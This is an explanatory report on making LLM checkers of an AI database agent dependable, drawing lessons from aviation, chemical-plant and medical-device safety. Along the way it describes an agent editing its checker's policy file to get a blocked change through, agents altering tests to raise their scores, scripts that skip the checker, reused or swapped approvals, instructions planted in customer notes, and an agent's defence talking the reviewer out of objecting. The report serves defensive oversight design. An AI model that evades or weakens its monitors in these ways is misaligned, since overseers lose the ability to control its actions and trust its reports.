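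Boeing's redesign addressed each weakness. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and doesn't activate if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can't move the stabiliser so far that the pilots lose control. The FAA also required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system.

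When the sensors disagree, the new MCAS switches itself off and the pilots get an alert, so in effect it fails open. This is safer because the aircraft can fly without MCAS, whereas a false activation could cause a crash.

MCAS is only partly comparable to the database checker. MCAS acted on the aircraft, while a veto leaves the database as it was. Repeated MCAS commands added up until the pilots could no longer counter them, but refusing the same deletion ten times affects the accounts no more than refusing it once. The pilots also had minutes at most to respond, and the engineer usually has longer. The comparison is much closer if the checker can rewrite commands or undo changes, or if it refuses a repair while a fault is already spreading.

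The more general mistake is to assume that a system is safe because it can act in only one direction. A checker that can only refuse is reassuring if the only danger is a bad change, just as a system that can only push an aircraft's nose down is reassuring if the only danger is that the nose is too high. The company should also ask what happens if the checker's only source of information is wrong, and whether the person who is supposed to correct the checker has time to do so.

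### Simplex and the doer/checker pattern

Control engineers can make refusal safe by pairing it with a fallback they already trust. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described this approach, the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

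Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow, simple program sorts lists correctly, but can't prove it for a fast, complicated one. They can still use the fast program safely:

1. The fast program may rearrange the items in the list but not add, remove or alter any.
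2. A simple, verified check confirms that the result is in order, which is much easier than sorting.
3. A timer limits how long the fast program can take.
4. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list.

The result is correct whatever the fast program does, and there is a limit on how long it takes. The same proof would work if a person did the sorting.

In an aircraft or a factory, a checker often can't tell whether a command is the right one. Sha's solution is to have it check something easier, namely whether the simple controller could still handle the system after the command. If the simple controller might not be able to, the checker rejects the command. Otherwise, it allows the command, even if it can't tell whether the command is right. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the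 older 747, in use for more than 25 years. The main controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary one can handle.

Self-driving vehicle engineers use a related design called the doer/checker pattern. A complex "doer" plans the route, and a much simpler "checker" enforces a safety limit, such as a minimum distance from obstacles. If the doer can override the checker by reporting that something is safe, the doer has to be as trustworthy as the checker, which defeats the purpose of the design. A simple checker is stricter than necessary. It may keep a car out of an alley it could barely fit through, but a more permissive checker would be more complex and harder to trust.

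The checker's information must also be trustworthy. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) proposes a monitor for self-driving cars whose trusted core includes the monitor's own software, the sensors, the low-level controls and the machinery that moves the car. On that view, MCAS's single sensor was part of the safety system, and so is the table of contracts that the database checker reads.

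A checker is usually simpler than the system it checks, but an LLM judge is about as complex as the agent it checks. Adding more judges does not supply the simple, dependable core that Simplex requires. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's lecture on Sha's 2001 paper, summarizes the paper's main conclusion as that reliability comes from such a core and not from the degree of diversity. Without this core, a refusal stops the agent's action but does not determine what the system should do next.

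### What an AI pipeline can fall back on

For much of the database agent's work, doing nothing is a good fallback. If the checker refuses to let the agent tidy up unused accounts, the accounts can wait. Other cases need something else:

| Fallback | Useful when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the database as it is | The change can wait | A fault is spreading or a deadline is close |
| Stop all changes to the data | A fault is spreading | Customers urgently need to make changes |
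| Restore a backup | A change has damaged the data | The backup is faulty, or newer data would be lost |
| Have the engineer follow a tested procedure | The problem is a familiar one | Nobody is available, or the engineer is out of practice |

The most common fallback in AI pipelines is to hand the problem to a person, and it is often the least tested. An engineer who has spent a year approving an agent's repairs may not have done one by hand in that time. The company can check whether the fallback works by holding drills with both the agent and the checker switched off.

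Sha's approach also suggests that the checker should test whether the company could undo a deletion within an hour, rather than whether the deletion is right. A short conventional program could check this, while judging whether a deletion is right may require knowledge of contracts, promises and the customer's intentions. The program would refuse any deletion unless a recent backup contained the affected accounts and the company had successfully restored a similar backup that month. The agent could still delete the wrong accounts, but the company could get them back. The approver that Wu and colleagues built is similar in that it can restore the previous state after trying out a command.

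Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify, and each applies to the backup. The agent must not be able to damage the backup, or one bad command could destroy both the accounts and the means of recovering them. Restoration must finish in time to prevent serious harm. It must also work when the agent, the checker or both have failed, so it can't depend on approval from either.

Some actions cannot be undone, such as a leak of customer data or a payment that the recipient has already withdrawn. A mistaken approval is final, so the only fallback is usually not to act, and letting such actions proceed unchecked when the checker is down is hard to justify. If the action is also urgent, like a payment that a customer needs that day, the company should decide in advance who may authorise it when the checker refuses or is down.

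## Who controls the checker, and what it can reach

Anyone who can edit the checker's settings or overrule it in an emergency has power over it. If the agent, or the team that runs it, can change how the checker decides, the checker isn't independent of them. Even an agent without bad intentions might make such a change. If someone asks it to get a blocked change through and it can edit the checker's policy file, doing so may be the quickest way to finish the task. *L3M* raises the same problem for agents that improve their own software. An agent that can alter the tests can raise its score without improving anything, so a different party should control the tests.

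### Six things to control

In the database example, someone could weaken the check, or hide what it did, in six ways:

| What to control | What the agent's team could do with it | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy or prompt | Describe bulk deletions as routine maintenance | Security administrator, with the contracts department approving the rule on contracts |
| Threshold | Refuse only at a risk score of 95, up from 50 | Security administrator |
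| Exceptions | Exempt the agent's own clean-up job | Security administrator, at the engineer's request and with an expiry date |
| Model version | Switch to a cheaper model | Security administrator, after a test |
| What gets checked | Send some changes through a script that skips the checker | Owner of the deployment service |
| Log | Remove refusals | The colleague who reviews it each week |

The security administrator is someone outside the agent's team who neither proposes nor approves database changes. The engineer would be a poor choice for this role, because an engineer who can raise the threshold can switch off the second check on their own approvals. A third person should control the log, so that nobody can loosen a rule and then erase the record of the change.

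Changing one of these settings can do as much damage as a bad deletion, so it should also take two people. A small company without a spare administrator could let the engineer approve changes that someone else has written, as long as neither can make a change alone.

The agent also must not be able to change the settings. Jing keeps the rules, the program that applies them and the log where the agent cannot write. It also stores a hash of the program and the rules there. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. In practice, any edit to the file changes the hash, so a later edit would be detectable.

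Control over what gets checked is easy to overlook, because actions that never reach the checker don't affect its error rates. The company can find these actions by comparing the database's own record of changes with the checker's log. If 1,040 changes ran last week and the checker gave verdicts on 1,000 of them, 40 bypassed it.

The log is safer on a different machine from the agent. OpenAI (2026), describing how it runs Codex internally, says that Codex can export users' prompts, approval decisions and the results of commands to a central logging system. The database company should also record which policy and model version produced each verdict, so that people can later work out which checker passed a harmful deletion.

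### Approvals tied to exact content

Control of the settings doesn't ensure that the deployment service runs what the engineer and the checker passed. Jing's September 2026 system, with its planner, policy gate, executor and auditor, guards against a swap in three steps:

1. When the gate approves an action, it records the hash of the file that will run.
2. The gate and the executor each compute the hash again before the file runs, and a difference stops it.
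3. The executor records the approval as used, so it can't authorise a second run.

Jing added parts of this only after tests showed they were necessary. In 31 cases of altered actions and misused approvals, the system blocked 61.3% without the executor's check and 90.3% with it. It blocked 77.8% of reused approvals before Jing made approvals single-use, and 100% after.

OpenAI sets a similar limit in Codex, where a user can allow one retry after a refusal, but only of the exact action refused.

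An approved command can have a different effect if it runs later, even if its text hasn't changed. A command to delete every account unused for five years will delete more accounts next month than it would today. The company could have the engineer approve a list of account numbers and make the approval expire after an hour. *L3M* deals with a related gap in the instructions for building software by having a person's approval cover the instructions, the files they include and the scripts they call. An edit to any of these withdraws the approval.

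Jing tested the whole system on 313 cases, which included ordinary work, openly dangerous actions, misused approvals and deliberate faults. The miss rate in the first example, 7.7%, comes from the 117 deliberate attempts to get past the controls. The table compares it with the rates for simpler arrangements:

| Arrangement | Harmful actions that succeeded | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts directly | 115 | 98.3% |
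| A simple rule-based gate | 51 | 43.6% |
| All four roles | 36 | 30.8% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 9 | 7.7% |

The sandbox stopped 27 of the 106 blocked actions, or about a quarter. That understates what it can do, because it comes last and can stop only what the rules missed. When Jing ran 88 of the harmful actions with and without the real sandbox, the sandbox stopped 45 that went ahead without it.

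Jing traces the full system's wrongful refusals, 11.1% of harmless actions, to a mismatch between two lists of permitted folders. The gate let the agent write to its workspace and a temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed only the session's working folder. If different people control the two lists, someone has to check that they match.

The study has a single author and has been submitted to the IEEE, but it has not yet been peer reviewed. It assumes that the agent can't modify the gate, the policy or the log. In one trial without the sandbox, two test actions deleted a protected file in the live system, so a company should test that assumption before relying on it.

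### Credentials and untrusted text

A checker that only returns a verdict can only block changes. But the database checker needs information about contracts, and the company might give it the deployment service's password as a shortcut. The checker could then change the database as well as judge changes to it. If it posts its comments through the engineer's account, it may also be able to approve proposals in the engineer's name. The veto rule's guarantee doesn't cover either case.

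The reviewer in *L3M* has no tools. It reads the proposed action and the agent's stated reason, and a conventional program looks for the verdict on one marked line of its reply. The program ignores any attempt by the reviewer to use a tool and treats a reply without a verdict as an objection.

The drawback is that such a checker can't look anything up. The company could have a conventional program fetch the contracts for the affected accounts and add them to the checker's input, so that the checker could read them without having a password.

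Even with read-only access, a checker that can read customer records and fetch web pages could leak the records. *L3M* has a second separation rule, which says that a process that can read private data may not also send data out. If the checker runs on a vendor's servers, every input leaves the company, so whoever chooses the inputs also decides what data goes out.

Customers can type anything into the notes on their accounts, and a checker that reads a note may treat part of it as an instruction. If the checker can only refuse, the worst result is a wrong verdict, and the engineer still has to approve the deletion. If the checker also has a password, whoever wrote the note may be able to influence how the checker uses that password.

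### The text returned with a refusal

A coding agent reads the reason for a refusal before deciding what to do next, so the checker has some influence over the next proposal. Suppose the checker rejects a proposal to delete 4,000 accounts and adds that deleting the 2,600 with no recorded activity would be acceptable. The agent proposes that, and the checker passes it. The checker has then judged a proposal that it largely wrote. Under the veto rule, the engineer still has to agree, but with automatic approval, one model has in effect both proposed and approved the deletion.

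Codex, like Claude Code, tells the agent not to work around a refusal. A model might not follow that instruction, so the next proposal needs its own full check.

In *L3M*, the agent and the reviewer can influence each other's decisions. Every verdict goes back to the agent, which can keep its action, choose another or withdraw. If the reviewer objects and the agent keeps the action, the agent writes a defence and the reviewer gives a second verdict. By default, a person decides only if the two still disagree.

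*L3M* reports how this worked on 37 software tasks in which the reviewer checked every shell command:

- The reviewer's first verdict was "safe" for about two thirds of the commands.
- The agent switched to a safer tool in about 6% of cases and withdrew the command in another 2%.
- About nine in ten second verdicts were "safe".
- Only 2.4% of the commands reached the point where a person would decide.

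These figures imply that more than 200 of every 1,000 commands ran after the reviewer objected, read a defence from the agent it was checking, and reversed its decision. Many of the objections may have been false alarms, and *L3M* doesn't report how many of the reversals were right.

Free text can also pass an outsider's words to the agent. If the checker quotes a customer's note in its reason, the note reaches an agent that can propose changes to the database. *L3M* describes a way to limit what reaches an agent that needs information from an untrusted web page. A separate model with no permissions reads the page, and a program accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear" as its answer. Text planted in the page can still change the answer, but the answer carries at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of information, assuming that its timing and any failures reveal nothing more.

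The company could limit refusals in the same way. A choice of eight fixed reasons, such as "active contract" or "no recent backup", carries at most 3 bits, while a 1,000-byte explanation can carry up to 8,000. The agent would receive the fixed reason and a list of the affected accounts from a conventional program, and the engineer would see the full explanation. With less detail, the agent would probably take longer to correct some proposals.

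### Explicit policy wording

The person who writes the checker's policy can affect its error rates more than the person who chooses the model. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) gave 23 models the same rules in two versions. One version defined each rule in a sentence, and the other added examples of what the rule covers and what it doesn't. Most of the models were a new type that returns a probability for each rule instead of writing text.

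The main test used 1,108 invented agent actions. With the examples, all 23 models detected more rule violations, by between 5.5 and 26.1 percentage points, and 21 also had fewer false alarms. The table shows the results for one of them, Jev 1.14:

| Policy | Violations missed | Harmless actions interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions only | 10.7% | 77 of 252 (30.6%) |
| Definitions and examples | 1.8% | 12 of 252 (4.8%) |

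Both of these error rates fell because the examples clarified where each rule stops applying, whereas moving the threshold usually lowers one rate and raises the other. With definitions alone, the eight leading models detected 85% to 90% of violations, so better wording for Jev helped more than replacing it with any of the others would have.

The gain didn't depend on listing commands for the model to recognise. When Beno replaced command and tool names in the examples with general descriptions, detection by the ten strongest models changed by at most half a point, though it fell by 2 to 10 points for six weaker models. The examples also improved detection for 22 of the 23 models on a second set of actions from 16 new scenarios.

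These results need some caution because Beno's company makes a policy engine that uses such models, and language models wrote and labelled the test actions. Beno makes no claim about deliberate attacks. Part of the gain comes from telling the models where the labellers drew the line, but a company also has to explain in its policy where its own rules draw the line.

For example, the database company's policy might start with "Refuse any change that permanently deletes customer data", then specify that this includes removing the only backup but not moving accounts to a recoverable archive. Someone from the contracts department can read and correct the policy. If it leaves such cases open, the model decides them, and a new version may decide them differently.

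Beno also tested checkers that saw only part of an action. Cutting 20 very long actions to roughly their first 16,000 characters reduced detection by 9 to 39 points for 19 of the 21 models. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a length limit set to save money can weaken the check as much as a bad policy. The company should refuse a proposal that is too long for the checker, or send it to a person.

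### Who can change the settings in coding agents

In Claude Code and Codex, the user's instructions and the project's files both shape what the agent proposes. Each product gives them some influence over the checker as well:

| Party | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Project files | Instructions that the classifier reads | Scripts that run at set points, unless an administrator blocks them |
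| User | Trusted destinations, extra rules and exceptions | A policy for the reviewer, unless an administrator has set one |
| Administrator | Rules that users can't remove | Compulsory settings, including the choice of reviewer |
| Vendor | Built-in rules | Built-in instructions for the reviewer |

Anthropic doesn't let a project's settings files change the classifier's rules, because a downloaded project could otherwise bring its own exceptions. According to Anthropic's guide to settings, those files can't make auto mode the default either. But the classifier does read CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that also guides the agent. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* describes an instruction in a project file as a preference and an administrator's policy as the only layer that a user can't unset. That describes CLAUDE.md's effect on the agent well, but an agent that can edit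 the file can also write part of the checker's instructions. The company should require someone else to approve changes to it.

Claude Code combines an administrator's rules with the user's. A user can't delete an administrator's ordinary block rule, but can add an exception that overrides it. An administrator who wants a firm limit has to use a rule that allows no exceptions. The firmest kind blocks an action before it reaches the classifier.

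Claude Code can also draft the list of destinations that the classifier trusts. It bases the draft on the project's files and the agent's recent commands, and the user accepts or rejects it as a whole. A destination that the agent recently sent data to by mistake could therefore end up on the list. Most edits to the settings files take effect during a running session. Claude Code can run a script when it detects such an edit, which a company could use to log the edits.

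OpenAI's *Managed configuration* explains how Codex administrators can impose requirements that users can't override. An administrator can choose the approver by making Auto-review compulsory, so that users can no longer choose to approve actions themselves. Administrators can also write rules for particular commands, but these can only forbid a command or require approval for it. The strictest matching rule applies, so such a rule can't loosen another one.

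Requirements set online can fail open, because Codex continues without them if it has no valid stored copy and can't download them. An administrator can also install requirements on each computer, and OpenAI uses both methods for its own staff.

### A new model version is a new approver

If the engineer left, the company would train a replacement and check their work before letting them approve deletions alone. It should treat a new version of the checker's model the same way, because the new version may miss different things even under the same name and policy. Jing warns that vendors may change hosted models without notice. The checker would then be replaced without anyone at the company deciding to do so, and the company's settings would look the same as before.

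Where the vendor allows it, the company can request a fixed version. Beno did this and also checked the version name returned with the answers, but one vendor still retired a model partway through the study. The version name is also only what the vendor reports, so to detect unreported changes, the company could send the checker the same 50 planted proposals every day. LLM judges vary from run to run, so one changed verdict means little, but several changes in the same direction are a reason to run a full test.

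A full test should compare the two versions case by case. Suppose the old version misses 17 of 200 planted deletions and the new one misses 12. The new version seems slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. But it might have caught 13 deletions that the old version missed and missed 8 that the old version caught. If all 8 involve accounts under long contracts, and the engineer also tends to miss those, the pipeline has become less safe for those customers.

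The company should also run these tests after a change of policy or threshold, instead of relying on the release notes. Jing found four faults in the four-role system, all by running tests rather than reviewing the design. One was a programming error that made part of the system refuse every request, which looked like extra caution.

The company can keep using the old version until a new one passes. If the vendor has already withdrawn the old version, a second engineer can review each deletion in place of the checker, and the company should postpone any deletions that aren't urgent.

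## How much trust a passed check can earn

A checker that passes the company's tests may still not be good enough to rely on, depending on which other safeguards the company drops once it has the checker. A poor checker mostly wastes time if every other safeguard stays, but if the company cancels the weekly log review, each problem the checker misses has one less chance of being noticed. Safety engineers use "credit" to mean the risk reduction that an organisation claims for a check when deciding what other safeguards it needs. Credit depends on which safeguards people drop because of a program, whereas the US defence standard's categories of control depend on what the program's output can do.

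### Three kinds of tool in aviation

DO-178C is the guidance that aviation companies normally follow to get aircraft software approved. It has five software levels, from A, where a fault could be catastrophic, to E, where a fault would not affect safety. Developers use many tools, such as compilers, which translate code into a form a computer can run, and programs that look for errors. A tool needs formal approval, known as qualification, if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output.

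Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, set out the reasoning implicit in DO-178C. Their argument for tools starts from the rule that a tool must provide at least as much confidence as the steps it eliminates, reduces or automates. DO-178C then applies three criteria, which depend on what a tool's errors could do. A companion document, DO-330, sets the work required at each of five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1 (the most demanding) to TQL-5. The levels below come from EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), guidance from the European aviation regulator:

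| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when its results also justify dropping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Only miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The same program can belong in either of the last two rows. Suppose an analyser searches code for calculations whose results are too large for the computer to store. If it only replaces a manual search, it belongs in the last row. If the developers also leave out the code that would handle an oversized result in flight, because the analyser found none, it belongs in the middle row. The analyser is no more likely to miss an error in the second case, but a miss is more dangerous.

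Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, explains that software verification relies on several filters and that the wider claim in the middle row amounts to removing one of them. A team without the evidence for TQL-4 can still use the tool at TQL-5, but it may claim credit only for checking the material the tool itself examines, so it cannot remove the other filter.

DO-178C doesn't apply to a customer database, but the company can sort its own options in the same way:

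| What the company does | Closest case in DO-178C |
|---|---|
| Adds the checker and drops nothing | No qualification needed |
| Lets the checker replace the engineer's review | A tool that could only miss an error |
| Also cancels the log review because of the checker | A tool whose results justify dropping other work |
| Lets the checker rewrite commands | A tool that could insert an error |

Replacing the engineer falls under the lightest requirements for aircraft software, which seems too lenient for the company because aircraft software passes through many other checks and the company has only two or three. The company should therefore ask what the check is used to omit, but it should not adopt the aircraft levels. It can also adopt the rule that a replacement must give as much confidence as what it replaces. If the engineer misses 5% of dangerous proposals, the checker must miss no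 more than 5%, so the company needs to know the engineer's miss rate before it can judge the checker's.

### What qualification would ask of an LLM judge

According to Holloway and Graydon, TQL-5 requires developers to define what the tool must do in their project, install it correctly, and show that the installed tool meets that definition. TQL-4 adds more detailed requirements for the tool itself, with tests that cover them. At TQL-3, the tests must also run every statement in the tool's source code, and the two highest levels require more thorough tests of the decisions in that code.

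An LLM judge could perhaps meet TQL-5, which doesn't depend on how the tool works inside, but the company would need a policy precise enough to test against. The judge probably could not meet TQL-4, which Pothon says requires a description of all the tool's functions. Nobody can write that description for a large language model. For the two most critical levels of software, an LLM judge could therefore probably earn credit only for the step it performs, and could not justify dropping others.

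Holloway and Graydon also point out that DO-178C establishes that software meets its requirements, but relies on a separate process to establish that meeting them would be safe. The company's policy for the judge would need a similar separate review.

### When a tool counts as an independent verifier

For the most critical software, someone other than the developer must carry out certain checks. DO-178C allows a tool to do this if the result is equivalent to a person's check. LDRA sells such tools, and its white paper *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification* adds that the verifier doesn't need to work for a different organisation or report to a different manager.

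Independence is meant to stop one misreading of a requirement from affecting both the design and its verification, according to the supporting guidance that Pothon quotes. Suppose a developer takes "inactive for five years" to mean that nobody has logged in, although some customers use the service without logging in. If a tool generates its tests from the developer's code, the tests will repeat the misreading and the code will pass. The tool is separate from the developer, but it doesn't reread the requirement as an independent person would have. LDRA similarly warns that code generated from a design model may match the model even if the model doesn't match the real world, so checks against the original requirements are especially important.

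A tool that replaces an independent person may itself need independent testing. EUROCAE / RTCA Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1041 Independence Meaning for DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0 Objective 5* (2024), an informational paper from an industry group, covers testing whether an installed tool does what its users need. At the two highest tool levels, the tool's developers should not write the cases for this test. The database company could follow the same rule by having someone who did not write the judge's prompt create the planted proposals.

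### Tools for industrial equipment and cars

IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related control systems, sorts software tools into three classes. T1 tools, such as text editors used for documents, contribute nothing to the running program. T2 tools can fail to reveal a fault but can't create one, and T3 tools, such as compilers, can create one. The standard doesn't put a tool that can only miss faults in a different class from one whose results are also used to justify dropping other work.

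ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, comes closer to that distinction. It classifies tools by whether a malfunction could introduce a fault or leave one undetected, and by how likely other measures are to prevent or catch the malfunction. A tool whose errors would probably be caught later needs no qualification. If the developers remove the later test, the same tool can move to the most demanding class. Under this approach, the company would need more evidence for its checker if it cancelled the log review.

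### Layers of protection in chemical plants

Chemical engineers decide how much credit to give alarms, valves and shutdown systems with a method called layer of protection analysis. The Center for Chemical Process Safety set it out in *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001). A safeguard earns credit only if it meets three conditions:

- It is effective, meaning that it can detect the problem in time and prevent the accident by itself.
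- It is independent of whatever started the problem and of every other safeguard that gets credit.
- It is auditable, so that people can inspect and test it to confirm that it works as claimed.

Take the heated tank that bursts if the pressure rises too far. Suppose its controller fails once in 10 years, the operator fails to respond correctly to one alarm in 10, and the relief valve fails one time in 100. The expected number of bursts per year is

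0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000 years. But if the alarm gets its pressure reading from the controller, the failure that starts the accident may also silence the alarm. The analyst then normally gives the operator's response no credit at all, and the estimate becomes one burst in 1,000 years.

The true figure may be better, since the alarm might still work after some controller failures, but giving the alarm no credit avoids having to estimate how often it would. For the same reason, the company could count its engineer and its checker as one safeguard whenever both rely on the agent's summary of a change.

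Engineers also usually expect a safeguard to cut the risk at least tenfold before they credit it. A checker with the 17% miss rate that Anthropic published for auto mode would cut it about sixfold, so it would get no credit by that standard even if it were fully independent. It would still stop about five in six dangerous actions, so a company can keep it for the harm it prevents without counting on it when deciding which other safeguards to keep.

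An LLM judge may also fail the third condition. If the vendor can change the model without notice, last quarter's test results may not apply to the checker now in use.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the events in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

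The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target, which a rotating turntable had to move into place. If the strong beam came on without the target, it hit the patient directly. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL relied more on software in the Therac-25 and did not duplicate all the hardware protection.

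AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors on the ground that extensive testing had reduced them. It included computer failures but attributed them to faulty hardware and random electrical disturbances. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion. AECL thus credited the software with replacing hardware interlocks in an analysis that excluded the software's most important way of failing.

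One of the faults was in a software check of the turntable's position. The program used a one-byte counter to decide whether to make the check, and added one to it on each pass. A byte holds only 256 values, so on every 256th pass the counter returned to zero and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed a button at that moment with the turntable in the wrong position, the beam could come on at full strength.

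Another fault, which appeared when operators edited the treatment settings quickly, was also present in the Therac-20. A physicist in Chicago found that the machine's fuses and breakers often tripped when new students entered settings in unusual ways. The software was making the same error, but the hardware prevented an overdose. The Therac-20's safety record therefore reflected the software and the interlocks together, and was weak evidence that similar software would be safe without the interlocks.

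The database company could easily make this mistake. A year without a bad deletion, with both the engineer and the checker in place, doesn't show what would happen with the checker alone. The engineer may have been catching the checker's misses all year, just as the fuses had been catching the software's errors.

AECL eventually added an independent hardware shutdown, among other changes.

### CrowdStrike's validator

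CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows and receives frequent updates about new threats. On 19 July 2024, one of these updates crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. A program called the Content Validator had checked the update and passed it because of a bug. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review* (2024) says the company released the update because it had tested the template behind it in March, earlier updates based on that template had worked, and the company trusted the validator's checks.

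The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why none of these had revealed the fault. The template defined 21 inputs and the validator expected 21, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. In the March test and the four earlier updates, the 21st input could take any value, so the software never read it. The July update was the first to require a particular value, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read an input that didn't exist.

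The earlier successes were evidence only about updates that didn't use the 21st input. The validator couldn't make up for the missing evidence because it had the same mistake as the template.

A staged release would have limited the damage without anyone having to foresee the fault. CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main software in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind, but threat updates went to all customers at once. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes, but this didn't fix the computers that had already crashed. If the update had first gone to only 1% of the affected computers, about 85,000 might have crashed.

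AECL had removed a safeguard from an older design, whereas CrowdStrike's trust in its validator had helped to justify releasing updates without one in the first place. After the outage, CrowdStrike corrected the validator, made the software check that an input exists before reading it, and introduced staged releases for threat updates.

### How many dangerous cases?

Suppose the company wants to show that its LLM judge misses fewer than 1% of dangerous proposals. If the true miss rate is p, the chance that the judge catches all of n independent cases is

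(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1%, the chance of catching all n cases first falls below 5% at n = 299. If the judge catches all 299, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. To support the same claim with one miss, the test needs 473 cases, and with two misses it needs 628. The company has to choose the size of the test in advance, because the 95% confidence no longer holds if it keeps adding cases until the result looks good enough.

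A good judge may well fail this test. A judge with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of catching all 299. A failure means the company can't yet make the claim, but it doesn't prove that the judge is bad.

The test cases also have to be independent. If the company writes 30 dangerous deletions and rewords each one ten times, it has 300 proposals, but the judge will probably give most versions of a deletion the same verdict. If the verdicts always match, the test has 30 independent cases, and a perfect score shows only that the miss rate is below about 10%. Running the judge repeatedly on the same proposal measures how consistent it is, but doesn't test it on new kinds of danger.

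Small samples leave a wide range of possible miss rates. Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from 52 real actions, which implies about nine misses. The 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, so in 1,000 such actions the classifier might miss anywhere from about 90 to 300.

Even that range assumes that the cases played no part in building the classifier, but Anthropic also used them to tune the first stage. A classifier often does better on cases its developers used than on new ones, so the true error rate may be higher than the rate in this sample. The company should use some of its planted proposals to improve the judge and save the rest for the final test.

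### Testing on what the engineer misses

Because the engineer and the judge may miss the same cases, the company needs to test the judge on proposals that the engineer has approved by mistake. If the engineer misses 5%, the company has to plant about 20 dangerous proposals to find one of these:

| Claim about the judge's misses among proposals the engineer missed | Such proposals needed, with no misses by the judge | Dangerous proposals to plant |
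|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 14 | about 280 |
| Below 10% | 29 | about 580 |
| Below 1% | 299 | about 5,980 |

The engineer would need nearly 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, to read 5,980 proposals at 20 minutes each. Supporting the claim of less than 10%, which matches the tenfold reduction expected in chemical plants, would take about five weeks. The company therefore has time to support a modest claim but probably not a strong one. It can reduce the work by adding real incidents in which an engineer approved a harmful change, as long as nobody has used them to tune the judge.

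If the company wants to remove the engineer, it needs a different test, because the judge will then face every dangerous proposal, including those that only the engineer used to catch. To show that the judge, like the engineer, misses fewer than 5% of them, the company needs at least 59 independent cases with no misses. These cases should come from the agent's real work where possible, because Ji and colleagues' tests on doubtful requests produced a far higher miss rate than Anthropic's.

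### When old results lose their force

When a qualified tool or its operating environment changes, EASA requires an analysis of the consequences and, in many cases, a new verification. Under its guidance, these changes include new tool versions and changes in how people use the tool. The same document allows companies to keep using some older development processes, but only if those processes have no known deficiencies, have already produced certified software at least as critical as the new software, and have not changed significantly. By that standard, a good record on column changes would not qualify the judge to approve deletions.

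A new model version is an obvious reason to test again. A new version of the agent is easier to overlook, because the checker stays the same. Suppose the checker misses 1% of crude errors and 50% of subtle ones, and the company switches to an agent that makes far fewer crude errors. The figures are invented:

| Per 10,000 proposals | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Crude errors | 90 | 5 |
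| Subtle errors | 10 | 10 |
| Errors the checker misses | 5.9 | 5.05 |
| Checker's miss rate | 5.9% | about 34% |

The new agent makes 85% fewer dangerous proposals, but only about 14% fewer get past the checker. The checker's miss rate has risen nearly sixfold because the new agent no longer makes most of the errors that the checker was good at catching.

The company is still slightly safer than before. The danger is in basing new plans on the old miss rate. If the company lets the new agent make ten times as many proposals, it should expect 150 errors. At the old miss rate of 5.9%, about 9 of them would get through, but the true number would be about 50.

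A passed check may deserve less trust after the agent's tasks change, even if the agent and the checker stay the same. If the agent starts handling customers' written requests as well as routine maintenance, more of its errors may come from misunderstanding what a customer meant, and the checker may be poor at catching those.

### A procedure for giving credit

The company can avoid most of these mistakes by separating the decision to add a checker from any decision to rely on it.

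1. **Record the existing safeguards before adding the checker.** For each one, the company should write down who carries it out, which actions it covers, what information that person uses, how long it takes, and how many planted errors it catches. The record should include informal habits, such as an engineer who calls the contracts department before a large deletion. Without it, nobody can later establish what the checker replaced.

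2. **Claim no credit at first.** The checker starts as a veto, and every other safeguard continues. The company assesses its risk as if the checker didn't exist, although it benefits from anything the checker catches. It also compares the engineer's reading times and results on planted errors with the original record. If they have worsened, the engineer is already giving the checker credit that nobody approved, and the company should deal with that before it measures anything else.

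3. **Measure the checker on what the other safeguards miss.** The company tests it on dangerous proposals that have got past the engineer and sorts the results by type of danger. It may find that the checker catches nearly all deletions without a backup but few that break a contract. It could then consider credit for the former and give none for the latter.

4. **Make each removal a separate, authorised decision.** The person who authorises it should not run the agent or the checker, or gain from the saved time. The decision should name the safeguard, the actions it will no longer cover, the evidence, and the harm that would follow if the checker passed everything. Reducing a safeguard counts too, such as giving the engineer half as long to read each proposal.

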